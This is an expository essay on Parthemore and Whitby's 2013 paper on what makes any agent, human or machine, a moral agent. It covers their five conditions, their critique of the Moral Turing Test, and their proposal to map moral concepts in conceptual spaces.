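# Parthemore and Whitby's "What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?" (2013)

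## The question the paper asks

In their 2013 philosophy paper *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?*, Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby ask what an agent of any kind, human or machine, must be like before others can rightly hold it morally responsible for what it does. They propose a set of preconditions, then discuss how to decide whether a particular agent meets them. They reject the Moral Turing Test, a pass-or-fail test that other philosophers had proposed, and instead suggest tools for mapping an agent's moral understanding.

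The paper appears in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, volume 5, issue 1, pages 105 to 129, and is listed under two titles. The publisher, World Scientific, uses *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?*, while Lund University's repository uses *When is any agent a moral agent?*, with an almost identical abstract. "When" is probably the older wording, because Parthemore and Whitby used it in 2012 to cite the article as forthcoming that December. Lund lists the article in issue 1, but Blay Whitby's profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists it in issue 2.

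Parthemore is a philosopher of concepts, the reusable parts of thoughts, and was then at Lund's Centre for Cognitive Semiotics, which studies meaning and signs. In a talk of March 2012, *The Unified Conceptual Space Theory*, Parthemore located concepts in the interaction between the thinker's mind and the surroundings, rather than in either one. Some of the mapping tools in the 2013 paper come from that theory. Whitby, at the University of Sussex, works on the ethics of computing and AI and, according to Whitby's *Biography*, sits on the ethics committee of BCS, the British professional body for computing. Whitby's 2008 article, as summarised on PhilPeople, already has something of the 2013 paper's approach. In it, Whitby replaced a set of tangled questions about moral machines with a single one: under what circumstances, if any, would people accept a moral judgement from a machine?

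### The field and the companion paper

Machine consciousness, the field that gave the journal its name, was small, and its standing was uncertain. The call for papers for *Machine Consciousness 2011*, a symposium held in York that April, described the field's aim as creating artefacts "which have, or model" mental characteristics such as self-awareness, emotion and imagination. Those are two very different aims, since a program can model a mental state without having one. The journal was also new, and its first issue came out in June 2009. In a launch announcement carried by the website Conscious Robots in 2008, World Scientific described the research as scattered across unrelated journals and the topic as "still highly controversial", and promised issues that would mix provocative theories with testable models. Three researchers with Sussex ties, Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance,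 chaired the York symposium and listed ethics among its six topics. Parthemore had already worked with all three on *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, a collective review of a book of papers edited by Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti. The journal stopped after 2014 and resumed in 2020 as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*.

Machine ethics, the attempt to build systems that make acceptable moral decisions, ran alongside it. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) observed that the two fields had developed independently but overlapped a good deal. The 2013 paper belongs to that overlap. Parthemore and Whitby came to it from the theory of concepts and from computer ethics, and neither was trying to build a conscious machine.

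Parthemore and Whitby soon wrote a sequel, "Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts", and presented it in July 2012 at The Machine Question, a symposium in Birmingham that was part of a congress marking Alan Turing's centenary. It is the first paper in the symposium's proceedings, which came out before the 2013 paper. A revised version, *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts*, appeared in December 2014 in the journal that had published the 2013 paper.

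In the first half of the companion paper, Parthemore and Whitby summarise the 2013 argument: the requirements for being a moral agent, the grounds for attributing moral agency, and the mapping proposal. The second half is new. It disputes claims that researchers had already built minimally conscious machines, and discusses how people ought to treat robot dogs and military robots. The 2013 paper can be cited directly for the definition of moral agency, the claim about artefacts and the rejection of a litmus test. The companion paper states the individual conditions compactly, and it is safer to credit their details to that paper because the emphasis may have changed between the two. The keywords suggest that it did. Those for the 2013 paper include "self" and "akrasia" (weakness of will), while the 2014 version of the companion paper drops both and adds "consciousness" and "autopoiesis" (the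 continual self-production that some biologists take to be the mark of life).

### Responsible, and appropriately so

"What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?" defines moral agency as the context in which others can "appropriately" hold an agent responsible for her actions and their consequences. The companion paper uses "condition" instead of "context" and also defines a moral agent as an agent whom one appropriately holds responsible for those things.

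The most important word in the definition is "appropriately". People swear at printers and scold cats, but that doesn't make a printer or a cat a moral agent. And a man whose friends excuse everything he does may still deserve blame. So the definition ties moral agency to the human practice of holding one another to account, while allowing that the practice can go wrong in particular cases. Someone could accept the definition and still reject all of Parthemore and Whitby's conditions, which are meant to explain when blame is appropriate. "Moral agent" is not a term of praise, since murderers are moral agents too, which is why courts can convict them.

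Many agents are not moral agents. A cat that knocks a glass off a table to get at the fish behind it acts with a purpose, but it can't owe anyone an apology. Parthemore and Whitby are willing to credit a number of non-human species with concepts, but they require far more of a moral agent. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) similarly separate basic, autonomous and moral agency. They deny that the AI systems of that year had genuine agency or autonomy, but leave open whether future systems could.

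A moral patient, by contrast, is a being with a welfare that others must take into account when they decide what to do. John Basl (2012) uses this definition in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, which follows Parthemore and Whitby's paper in the Birmingham proceedings. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, while most adults are both. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it for poor weeding. Whether the owner wrongs the robot is a question about patients, and Torrance thinks the answer depends largely on whether the robot can really suffer. If the robot dug up a neighbour's roses, whether it was to blame would be a question about agents. A yes to either question does not imply a yes to the other.

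The 2013 paper is about moral agents. The companion paper distinguishes them less consistently from moral patients. In it, the authors hold that kicking AIBO, a robotic dog that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006, is wrong because the robot resembles a living dog, and that the proper attitude is to treat it, to a limited extent, as if it were a moral agent. But kicking a real dog is surely wrong because the dog gets hurt, which is a fact about a patient, and not because the dog could be held responsible for something.

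### Why good outcomes are not enough

For Parthemore and Whitby, a moral agent must produce the right consequences for the appropriate reasons and by the appropriate means. A machine that reliably does what a decent person would do does not qualify on that basis alone. They contrast this usage with that of Wendell Wallach, a founder of machine ethics, who with Colin Allen had called a system "functionally moral" if it can evaluate whether the actions open to it are safe and acceptable. The contrast is a little unfair, since a system that weighs its options already does more than produce good results. Still, a system could meet Wallach and Allen's requirement without understanding why anything is wrong.

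The following example is not from the paper. Two agents each find a wallet containing cash and an identity card, and each carries it to the address on the card. The first does this because it understands that the money belongs to someone who will miss it, and that keeping it would be taking what is not its own. The second follows a fixed rule of delivering any wallet it finds to the printed address. The actions and outcomes are the same and only the reasons differ, so someone watching could not tell which agent was which.

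Suppose the wallet also contains a letter showing that the owner has fled a violent husband who still lives at the address on the card. The first agent can recognize that delivering the wallet there would harm the person it means to help, and it can look for another way to return it. The second follows its rule and delivers the wallet to that address as before. If harm follows, it makes sense to ask an agent of the first kind why it ignored the letter, but with the second kind we would have to ask whoever wrote the rule. The means can also be wrong even when the reason and the result are good, as when a finder breaks a window to leave the wallet on the kitchen table.

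A programmer could add a rule about letters, and then another about forged letters. At what point would enough rules amount to understanding? The requirement of appropriate reasons cannot answer this without an account of what it is to grasp a moral reason. Parthemore and Whitby look for that account in the agent's concepts.

Taken literally, the requirement would also exclude thieves, who act for bad reasons and often by bad means, even though others hold them responsible. The sensible reading is that a moral agent must be *able* to act for moral reasons, whether or not it does so in a given case. This fits Parthemore and Whitby's later demand that the agent be able to reflect on the rightness and wrongness of what she thinks and does. On this reading, an honest adult who hands in a wallet out of habit is still a moral agent, since she could have given the reason if asked.

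Parthemore and Whitby link the requirement to a view about right action, on which doing the right thing also depends on motive, means and consequences together. Utilitarians and most other consequentialists reject that view because they judge acts by their results. Parthemore and Whitby acknowledge the disagreement and leave the defence for another occasion, but the disagreement probably matters less to their argument than they suggest. A utilitarian can say that returning the wallet was right whatever the finder's motive, and still think that only a finder who understands reasons can fairly be blamed. The argument of the 2013 paper depends only on what makes an agent answerable, which is a separate question from what makes an act right.

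### Why the question about machines misleads

Parthemore and Whitby approach moral agency by asking what an artefact would need to be a moral agent. They call this question "a useful way into discussion but ultimately misleading", and in the companion paper they call it a red herring.

The question of what makes any agent a moral agent is useful when deciding whether to blame a machine. People who blame an adult neighbour for a broken promise don't first check that she has a concept of herself or knows what a promise is, because they take both for granted. A machine may do some of the things people do but lack the rest, so anyone who declines to blame it has to work out which missing capacity matters.

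It is a mistake to treat the question about machines as a separate topic with its own test, because the definition of moral agency doesn't mention what an agent consists of or where it came from. If a robot fails to qualify because it doesn't grasp right and wrong, so does a small child who doesn't grasp them. And if a robot did have everything that makes adults responsible, it would be responsible too, even though someone built it. The paper therefore asks what makes *any* agent a moral agent. Parthemore kept this approach in a later seminar paper, *Assessing Agency, Moral and Otherwise* (2017), which starts from the position that what matters is what qualifies certain agents as moral agents, "whatever their origins". In the companion paper, Parthemore and Whitby accept that a moral agent need not be conventionally biological or a product of natural evolution.

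Not everyone could agree that the machine question is a red herring. According to Wallach and colleagues, Torrance argued in 2008 that only biological organisms can be genuinely conscious. Anyone who accepts this, and also thinks that moral agents must be conscious, must conclude that conventional machines cannot be moral agents. Treating the question as a red herring therefore assumes that the requirements for responsibility can be stated without specifying what an agent is made of, and that something other than a natural organism could in principle meet them.

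A standard worded the same way for humans and machines may still be easier for humans to meet. One of the five conditions in the companion paper is that the agent be alive in some substantive sense. Every human candidate meets this condition automatically, but Parthemore and Whitby knew of no machine consciousness researcher who claimed that a machine did. They concluded in 2012 that no existing artefact they were aware of met their standard, though they thought an artificial moral agent was conceivable and, on the face of it, theoretically possible.

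## The conditions for being a moral agent

In the companion paper, Parthemore and Whitby set five conditions on a moral agent. It must belong to a moral community, have a suitable body, and be alive. It must also have sophisticated concepts, be aware of itself as the one who thinks and acts, and be able to use signs. They present the conditions in this order because they think each one depends on those before it.

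### An order taken from a theory of meaning

The order adapts a theory by Jordan Zlatev, who studies language and signs at Lund. In *The semiotic hierarchy* (2009), Zlatev distinguished four levels of meaning: life, consciousness, the sign function (the ability to use one thing to stand for another) and language. Each level depends on the one below it.

Parthemore and Whitby argue that a theory of responsibility needs a theory of meaning, because people who hold an agent to account assume that her actions have a moral meaning for her and for the people around her. A falling branch can break a window, but the broken window means nothing to the branch. Their theory of meaning keeps Zlatev's general scheme but changes several of its levels.

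| Zlatev's level | Condition in the companion paper | What Parthemore and Whitby changed |
|---|---|---|
| Taken for granted | Embedded and embodied | They state it as a condition |
| Life | Alive | Nothing |
| Consciousness | A sophisticated conceptual agent | They discuss concepts here, since they think concepts and consciousness never occur apart |
| No separate level | Self-consciously aware | They add it as a further level |
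| Sign function | A user of signs | Nothing |
| Language | None | They leave it out, since gestures or pictures are enough |

In *Meaning making from life to language* (2018), Zlatev revised the scheme, finding the original too static and one-directional, and too much like the medieval ladder of being, with plants at the bottom and God at the top. In the revised version, the higher levels also reshape the lower ones, and the borders between levels are less sharp. It also adds a level for intersubjectivity, which covers meanings that people share without signs, such as those of a joint action.

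The revision suits the companion paper in one way, because concepts and consciousness depend on each other there, which a strict hierarchy of conditions doesn't allow. But it also draws attention to a problem with the lowest condition, belonging to a moral community. Such a community consists of moral agents, who must already have concepts, self-awareness and signs. Belonging can come first for a child, who is born into a community that others have made, but it can't have come first for the species.

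### A community, a body and a life

Parthemore and Whitby hold that a moral agent needs other moral agents and a shared practice of giving moral reasons. Some of her moral thinking may be private, but they think the rest is social from the beginning and isn't just the sum of individual opinions. Someone shipwrecked alone on an island presumably remains a moral agent, because she keeps what she learned from other people. So the condition seems to be more about where an agent's moral reasoning comes from than about whether other people are around her now.

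A moral agent needs a body to carry out the actions for which others hold her accountable, and to give them evidence that they are right to hold her accountable. Very limited movement can be enough. For example, a paralysed woman who writes letters by moving her eyes can insult people and apologize to them.

The requirement that a moral agent be alive is more surprising. Parthemore and Whitby quote Zlatev's argument that only living systems are capable of meaning, because things have intrinsic value only for them. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the temperature matters only to the people in the room. Sugar does matter to the bacterium that swims towards it, because the bacterium will die if it fails to find food. Parthemore and Whitby agree that meaning has to be meaning for the agent herself, and that it is ultimately grounded in a system's effort to preserve its own organization.

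Parthemore and Whitby use autopoiesis, or "self-production", to say what counts as alive. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, and these components keep the network going and set it apart from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory makes cars, but people from outside build and repair the factory, so Maturana and Varela would call it allopoietic. A cell also makes its own boundary, whereas an outside observer has to decide where the factory ends, for example whether it includes the car park.

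Maturana and Varela define a system of either kind by how it is organized, and allow its components to be anything that can be organized in that way. The definition doesn't mention carbon, DNA or evolution, so an engineer could in principle build something that is alive in their sense. Parthemore and Whitby adopt autopoiesis for this reason, to avoid the narrow biological view that some critics attribute to the philosopher John Searle. They even accept that a moral agent could have no normal history. Their example is Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Zlatev rejects this possibility. Parthemore repeated the general point in *The Case for Protoconcepts* (2014), where he argued that thinking presupposes life, though not necessarily life with a particular biological form or evolutionary past.

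However, autopoiesis (self-production) falls well short of explaining responsibility. It might explain why things matter to a bacterium, but what matters to a bacterium is staying alive, and moral agents sometimes give up their lives to keep a promise or save a stranger. Being alive can at most give an agent a stake in what happens. The moral content has to come from something else, which in the companion paper is mainly concepts.

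### Concepts

On this view, concepts let an agent respond consistently to new situations. Parthemore describes them as stable enough to apply in any number of contexts and flexible enough to adjust to each one. An agent can also combine them freely, which the philosopher Gareth Evans expressed as the generality constraint. Semler gives an example in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), where anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. The agent also controls her concepts, in that she can think about a fox when none is in sight.

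Parthemore contrasts concepts with protoconcepts, the inborn predispositions from which he thinks concepts grow. Protoconcepts are too few to combine productively and too general to revise, and the agent has no control over them. He believes that concepts come before language, both in evolution and in a child's life. In his doctoral thesis, *Concepts enacted* (2011), Parthemore argued that a full account of concepts must treat them as both representations and abilities. Having the concept of a lie, for instance, involves knowing that certain statements are lies and knowing how to spot or tell one. The thesis also develops the unified conceptual space theory, which combines all of an agent's concepts in a single geometric model.

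Parthemore and Whitby also require a moral agent to have an explicit concept of morality, both as a general guide to being a moral agent and as a specific guide to what to do now. Semler disagrees with them about consciousness but agrees that moral agents need moral concepts, and uses this to explain why toddlers are not moral agents even though they act. Semler adds that an agent with moral concepts can probably tell moral rules from mere conventions. A child who has these concepts knows that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

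Parthemore and Whitby also require a moral agent to have an implicit concept of what a concept is, and they expect this to be their most controversial requirement. The agent must be able to turn her attention from the things she is thinking about to the thoughts themselves, though she need not be able to define the word "concept", which many adults could not do. For example, a man who is angry with his brother is thinking about his brother, but if he then wonders whether his anger is fair, he is thinking about his own thought. Parthemore and Whitby hold that an agent who could never do this could not reflect on whether her thoughts and actions are right.

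She must also have a practical grasp of three kinds of moral inference. First, if she knows it is wrong to take other people's belongings, she should see that it would be wrong to take a colleague's lunch from the office fridge. In symbols, if *y* is wrong and *x* ⊂ *y*, meaning that every case of *x* is also a case of *y*, then *x* is wrong. Second, if the colleague takes her lunch and she thinks this was wrong of him, she should see that it would also be wrong for her to take his. Third, if she has learned separately that it is wrong to take a colleague's lunch, to ride off on a neighbour's bicycle and to spend a flatmate's rent money, she should be able to work out that it is wrong to use what belongs to others without their permission. These three acts are *w*, *x* and *y*, and the general principle covers a wider class, *Z*, that contains them all.

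Each of these inferences can go wrong if an agent applies it mechanically. Taking belongings is usually wrong, but she may grab the colleague's allergy injector to save a visitor who can't breathe. Swapping the roles fails when they differ in a way that matters. For example, a nurse may take away a patient's lunch before an operation, but the patient may not take the nurse's. And someone who generalizes too far from the lunch, the bicycle and the rent might conclude that it is wrong to take anything, even a free newspaper. To get these cases right, an agent has to know which features of a case matter and why, and a list of approved inferences doesn't supply that knowledge.

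A programmer could easily write software that takes the step from the general rule to the lunch, so taking that step doesn't show that an agent understands why theft is wrong. Semler defines moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which adds something the three inferences leave out. On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion from similar but not identical reasons. An agent who had these abilities and could also make the three inferences would have gone a long way towards grasping a moral reason. She could see why the letter in the lost wallet changes what she ought to do, even if nobody had given her a rule about letters.

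### The self

Parthemore and Whitby say that any agent with concepts has at least an implicit concept of itself, which they call the keystone that allows its other concepts to work. A cat that squeezes under a fence takes account of its body's size, though it presumably never reflects on having a body. The psychologist Ulric Neisser called this unreflective self-awareness the ecological self.

Parthemore and Whitby argue that a moral agent needs an explicit concept of herself as a being that thinks and intends, because nobody can hold her responsible if she has no idea that *she* is the one responsible, "and not the person over there". She must be able to hold herself responsible, which requires her to be fully conscious of herself.

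Suppose a man watches security footage of someone taking a colleague's lunch from the office fridge, and thinks that person ought to apologize. Then he recognizes the coat as his own and realizes that he took the wrong box that morning without noticing. He still thinks the person in the footage should apologize, but only now does he see that he is that person. An agent that could never think "that was me" would always be in his earlier position. It might judge every action in the footage correctly and never see a reason to make amends for any of them. It also couldn't reason from "wrong when he does it to me" to "wrong when I do it to him", because that inference requires a concept of oneself.

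Other people could punish such an agent, whatever it thought of itself, and punishment might even change its behaviour, as it does with dogs. But holding an agent responsible also involves expecting it to accept that it did wrong and to answer for it, and this agent could do neither. Parthemore and Whitby's case for this condition is strong, probably the strongest for any of the five.

An engineer might try to give a robot this kind of self-awareness by having it record its own past actions. This record would help the robot establish who did what, but the robot could store the entry "unit 7 took the lunch" and treat unit 7 like any other item in its records. To meet the condition, it would have to treat the entry as the man treats the film once he has recognized his coat. A programmer might link every entry about unit 7 to an apology routine, but that would only add another rule.

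### Weakness of will

Parthemore and Whitby list akrasia, or weakness of will, among the keywords of their 2013 paper. As Thero explains in *Two Varieties of Akrasia* (2024), most accounts agree that an akratic agent honestly believes she should do something, because it is obligatory or best, but fails to do it at the moment of action. For example, a woman is akratic if she is sure that she ought to leave her colleague's lunch alone but eats it anyway.

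Weakness of will is not one of the five conditions in the companion paper, but it is clearly connected with them. An agent can only act against her own judgement if she has judged what she ought to do and recognizes that judgement as hers. A delivery robot that drops a parcel has malfunctioned, but it would be odd to call it weak-willed unless it had first concluded that it ought to hold on.

Philosophers disagree about whether akrasia ever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates that nobody can do one thing while fully and genuinely believing he ought to do another. On that view, the woman at the fridge didn't really believe she should leave the lunch alone. Others, such as Gideon Rosen, hold that a person is blameworthy only if she knew she shouldn't do something and did it anyway. Together, these views imply that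 nobody is ever to blame for anything, which is a good reason to reject at least one of them.

### Signs

The last condition is that a moral agent must be able to give evidence of her moral agency through some conventional system of signs. A handshake, for example, stands for friendship among people who know the convention. Göran Sonesson, one of the semioticians Parthemore and Whitby draw on, counts a mirror image as a sign in the right circumstances, because a viewer can tell the image from what it shows. Parthemore and Whitby are stricter and also require that someone intend to communicate. They expect that anyone assessing a candidate would want to look at how its use of signs developed, as researchers do with young children, though an unusual development wouldn't rule the candidate out.

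Being able to communicate looks more like a condition for recognizing a moral agent than for being one. If a stroke leaves a woman fully conscious but unable to move or signal, she can no longer answer her family's questions about the money she stole last year. She still stole it, and she may regret it. A better argument for the condition is that nobody could acquire moral concepts without exchanging reasons with other people, which requires signs of some kind. But that would show only that a moral agent must have used signs at some time, as the woman did before her stroke.

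### Necessary conditions and the burden of proof

Parthemore and Whitby believe that all five conditions are necessary. They call the conditions "descriptive rather than stipulative", meaning that they do not make it true by definition that a moral agent has a body or is alive. Anyone who proposes a moral agent that fails one of the conditions must explain why people should still count it as one.

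A condition can be necessary and still leave room for someone to argue for an exception, as long as it isn't part of the meaning of "moral agent" in the way that being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". Biologists generally hold that life needs liquid water, for example, but this isn't true by definition. Someone who reported an organism that lived without water would face hard questions, but might turn out to be right. Parthemore and Whitby can consistently call a condition necessary and leave room for such arguments if they mean something similar, that is, if they think there are no exceptions, admit that they could be mistaken, and ask those who disagree for their reasons.

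Their treatment of a virtual agent, one that exists only in a computer simulation, is less open than this. A defender of such an agent might point out that it has a virtual environment and, in a weak sense, a virtual body. Parthemore and Whitby reply with Zlatev's principle that a model of something is not the thing itself. The principle is right about some things, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet, but wrong about others, since a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether moral agency is more like a storm or more like addition, so the principle can't settle the question. If the principle did apply, it would exclude every virtual agent in advance, and the condition would in effect be stipulative after all.

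Parthemore and Whitby could answer better by going back to autopoiesis. A simulated cell doesn't keep itself going, because the computer does that for it and would keep running if the cell were deleted. Self-maintenance is at least something the virtual agent lacks. But this answer depends entirely on the requirement of life, which has less support than the requirements about concepts and the self. When they ask why anyone would hold an agent responsible if it had no concept of right and wrong, it is hard to think of a good answer. There are already some answers to the same question about an agent that isn't alive. As Semler notes, several theories of group agency count corporations as moral agents, and a corporation isn't alive, though its members are.

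Parthemore and Whitby don't claim that their five conditions are sufficient, because the conditions remain abstract. But that only makes them hard to apply. The definition of a triangle is abstract too, and it is still sufficient. A better reason is that the five conditions don't include free will or autonomy. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, report that several philosophers also require free will or autonomy, among them Kenneth Himma, whose conditions include the capacity to make free choices. If a surgeon secretly implanted a device that fixed all of a woman's decisions, she could still have a body, a community, moral concepts, a sense of herself and a language, but it would hardly be fair to blame her for what the device made her do.

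Behdadi and Munthe would drop the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and ask instead how far people should include machines in practices such as praise and blame. They also reverse the burden of proof. They would rather mistakenly treat some things as moral agents than exclude a real one. This caution is easier to defend for moral patients, because a being that can suffer may suffer badly if people wrongly exclude it. Counting too many things as agents also does harm. Parthemore and Whitby give the case of an "autonomous" military robot that malfunctions and kills a dozen civilians. If people treat the robot as even partly to blame, its operator, its manufacturer and the officers who gave the orders can more easily avoid answering for the deaths.

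## How to attribute moral agency without a pass-or-fail test

Nobody can see a concept of right and wrong or a sense of self, so a list of conditions for moral agency isn't enough to find out whether a particular agent meets them. In *What Makes Any Agent a Moral Agent?*, Parthemore and Whitby propose mapping the agent's moral understanding, and they reject the obvious approach of giving it an exam.

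### The Moral Turing Test

The exam Parthemore and Whitby have in mind is the Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000. It adapts Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about right and wrong, and the machine passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Because judges might identify a machine by answers that are better than a person's, Allen and colleagues also suggested a comparative version. In that version, the judge decides whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

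In the companion paper, Parthemore and Whitby accept that such a test may suit Allen and colleagues' idea of moral agency, which concerned the results of actions more than how an agent arrives at them. It doesn't suit an account on which the agent's reasons matter. The two finders of the lost wallet produce the same result, so a judge who looked only at results would have to pass both. This objection is slightly unfair to a test that consists of conversation, because the judge can ask for reasons, although a machine can learn to imitate those too.

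Psychologists have since tried versions of the test on language models. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed nearly 300 US adults ten pairs of short passages about why some act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, an undergraduate had written one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4 the other. Before they knew that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, participants identified it more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because participants recognized its passages by their higher quality.

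Judges' verdicts may also depend heavily on who they believe wrote an assessment. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that 230 participants preferred language models' moral assessments to those of humans, but were less likely to agree with an assessment if they thought a machine had written it. Neither experiment helps to decide whether a language model could be to blame for anything.

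Parthemore and Whitby's main objection is that any litmus test for moral agency would be "grossly unethical", because people would draw too many unwarranted conclusions from a simple failure. A candidate who was merely odd, or bad at conversation, might no longer be treated as someone who can make a promise or be held responsible for what she did. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has seriously proposed a general test of this kind for humans.

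Courts sometimes decide that a person isn't responsible, but they don't routinely require adults to prove that they are moral agents. In England, for example, an adult defendant can plead insanity, but a court looks into a defendant's sanity only when somebody has raised a doubt about it. No court there can convict a child under ten, and this limit applies without anyone examining the child.

A defender of the test could concede that failing it shows nothing and treat only a pass as significant. That would answer the moral objection but leave the problem of imitation. Philosophers still debate the test. Bohn defended it in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a second defence in 2025.

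Parthemore and Whitby also think that people who treat the imitation game as a pass-or-fail test have misread Turing. They quote Whitby's earlier view that Turing wanted to show the importance of human attitudes, and did not intend the game as a working definition of intelligence. On this reading, the game is a thought experiment that encourages readers to think about thinking and to notice that ideas about it can change. They also point out that Turing expected little of the machine, predicting only that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. They may well be right about Turing, but Allen and colleagues' test could still be a good one, whatever Turing meant by his.

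### Three signs

Parthemore and Whitby suggest three signs of moral agency that an observer can look for, adapted from Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels's work on whether animals have concepts. First, the agent can derive general moral principles from particular cases and apply general principles to particular cases. Second, she uses this ability to behave flexibly, especially in unfamiliar situations. Third, she shows surprise or frustration when something violates her moral expectations.

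A girl agrees to share a cake equally with her brother, but he eats three quarters of it. She is indignant, whereas she would have been surprised if the cake had collapsed in the oven. If she can explain that people should keep their agreements, and the next day keeps one of her own about who sits by the car window, she has shown the other two signs.

Parthemore and Whitby treat these signs as evidence of moral agency, as a fever is evidence of an infection. They don't think moral agency consists in showing the signs. This is their answer to the worry that they have replaced one behavioural test with another, since the signs are all things that an agent does.

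This answer is sound, but it fits awkwardly with Parthemore and Whitby's claim that an agent must show at least these three signs before anyone can appropriately attribute moral agency to her. An agent who didn't show them would be in much the same position as one who had failed the exam. The main difference is that the exam has no set day, so an observer can keep looking.

The strength of the evidence depends on what else could explain it. Nobody has trained the girl to act indignant about cake, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which contains moral argument. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), when leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of particular cases, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. That is at least close to the first sign. But a model may imitate the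 form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

Parthemore and Whitby believe that no agent could show the three signs without meeting all five of their conditions, including being alive. If a machine that isn't alive seems to show the signs, they must either give up this belief or say that the machine's indignation isn't real. They would presumably say it isn't real. But then an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the third sign is present, and has to know something about what produces the behaviour.

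### Concepts as regions in a space

The mapping proposal is meant to describe how the agent's concepts are organized. It starts from a theory by Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund, who models concepts as regions in a geometric space. Zenker and Gärdenfors (2015) introduce the theory briefly in *Applications of Conceptual Spaces*.

Each dimension of a conceptual space stands for a quality that can vary. The space of colours, for instance, has the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. These dimensions are "integral", which means nothing can have a value on one without having a value on the others. Hue and size are separable, because someone can give an object's hue without giving its size. Distance in the space represents difference, so green is closer to blue than to red.

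The theory also uses prototypes, the most typical members of a category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. If each category has a prototype at some point in the space, a simple way to divide up the rest is to assign each point to the category with the nearest prototype. The resulting regions form a Voronoi tessellation. If distance is ordinary straight-line distance, every region is convex, meaning that anything directly between two members of a category also belongs to it.

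Parthemore and Whitby apply this to lying. Their dimensions for a lie include how far the speaker leaves out relevant facts and how far she includes false information. They assign no numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, with omitted facts listed first, the prototype of a lie of omission might be at (0.9, 0.1) and that of a lie of commission at (0.1, 0.9).

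Now suppose that a man selling a car says it has had "a little work done", when in fact a garage rebuilt it after a serious crash. He has mostly withheld facts, but he has also shaded the truth, so his statement might be at (0.7, 0.3). Its distances from the two prototypes are:

- omission: √((0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.1 − 0.3)²) = √0.08 ≈ 0.28
- commission: √((0.1 − 0.7)² + (0.9 − 0.3)²) = √0.72 ≈ 0.85

The statement is therefore a lie of omission. The border between the two categories is the diagonal line where the two scores are equal.

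With only these two prototypes, the rule would classify every statement as one kind of lie or the other, even a full and accurate one. The map needs a third prototype, for honest statements, say at (0, 0). The seller's remark is about 0.76 from that point, so it is still a lie of omission.

But suppose the seller thinks that nobody can lie by keeping quiet. His map has prototypes for honesty and lies of commission, but none for lies of omission. On his map the remark is 0.76 from honesty and 0.85 from the only kind of lie he recognizes, so it counts as honest. If an examiner asked him and his customer whether lying is wrong, both would say yes, but their maps show where they disagree. This is an advantage over a test that produces only a pass or a fail.

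### One space for all of an agent's concepts

Gärdenfors's theory gives an agent many separate conceptual spaces, such as one for colours and another for musical tones. Parthemore's unified conceptual space theory joins them into a single space with three axes that every concept shares. The 2013 paper discusses how to use the unified theory to explore an agent's moral space, and the companion paper works through one concept, LIE.

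On the axis of generality, a lie is a kind of moral action, cheating on your taxes is a kind of lie, and cheating on your 2012 income taxes is more specific still. The axis of abstraction runs from concrete things to thoughts about thoughts. A mask is a concrete counterpart of a lie because it presents a false face, while a lie to cover a lie and a lie about lying are more abstract than an ordinary lie. Moving along the axis of alternatives means changing the value of one or more of a concept's dimensions to reach a neighbouring concept. For example, withholding fewer facts and adding more falsehoods leads from lies of omission to lies of commission.

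The theory also connects each concept to more distant parts of the space. In Parthemore (2015), *Specification of the unified conceptual space, for purposes of empirical investigation*, the concept of pitching a ball has grasping, aiming and releasing as its parts. Other links connect a concept to its dimensions and to things usually associated with it. For example, birds are associated with flying, though ostriches don't fly.

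Parthemore wrote a mind-mapping program called Charley to put the theory into practice. In most such programs, users write down ideas and draw whatever links they like between them. Charley's users divide a nearly empty space into regions, then enter a region and divide it further. The hope is that people will find it easier to examine and revise their concepts once they have put them on a screen. In 2015 the program was still a proof of concept. Users could move freely along the axis of generality, but they could see alternatives in only two dimensions, and the axis of abstraction was missing.

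Charley maps whatever its user enters, which suits a person exploring her own idea of a lie but makes it harder to assess a machine. If the machine draws its own map, the observer has to trust that the map is accurate. Otherwise she has to infer the map from what the machine says and does. Either way she relies on behaviour again, though she may learn much more from it than whether the machine passed.

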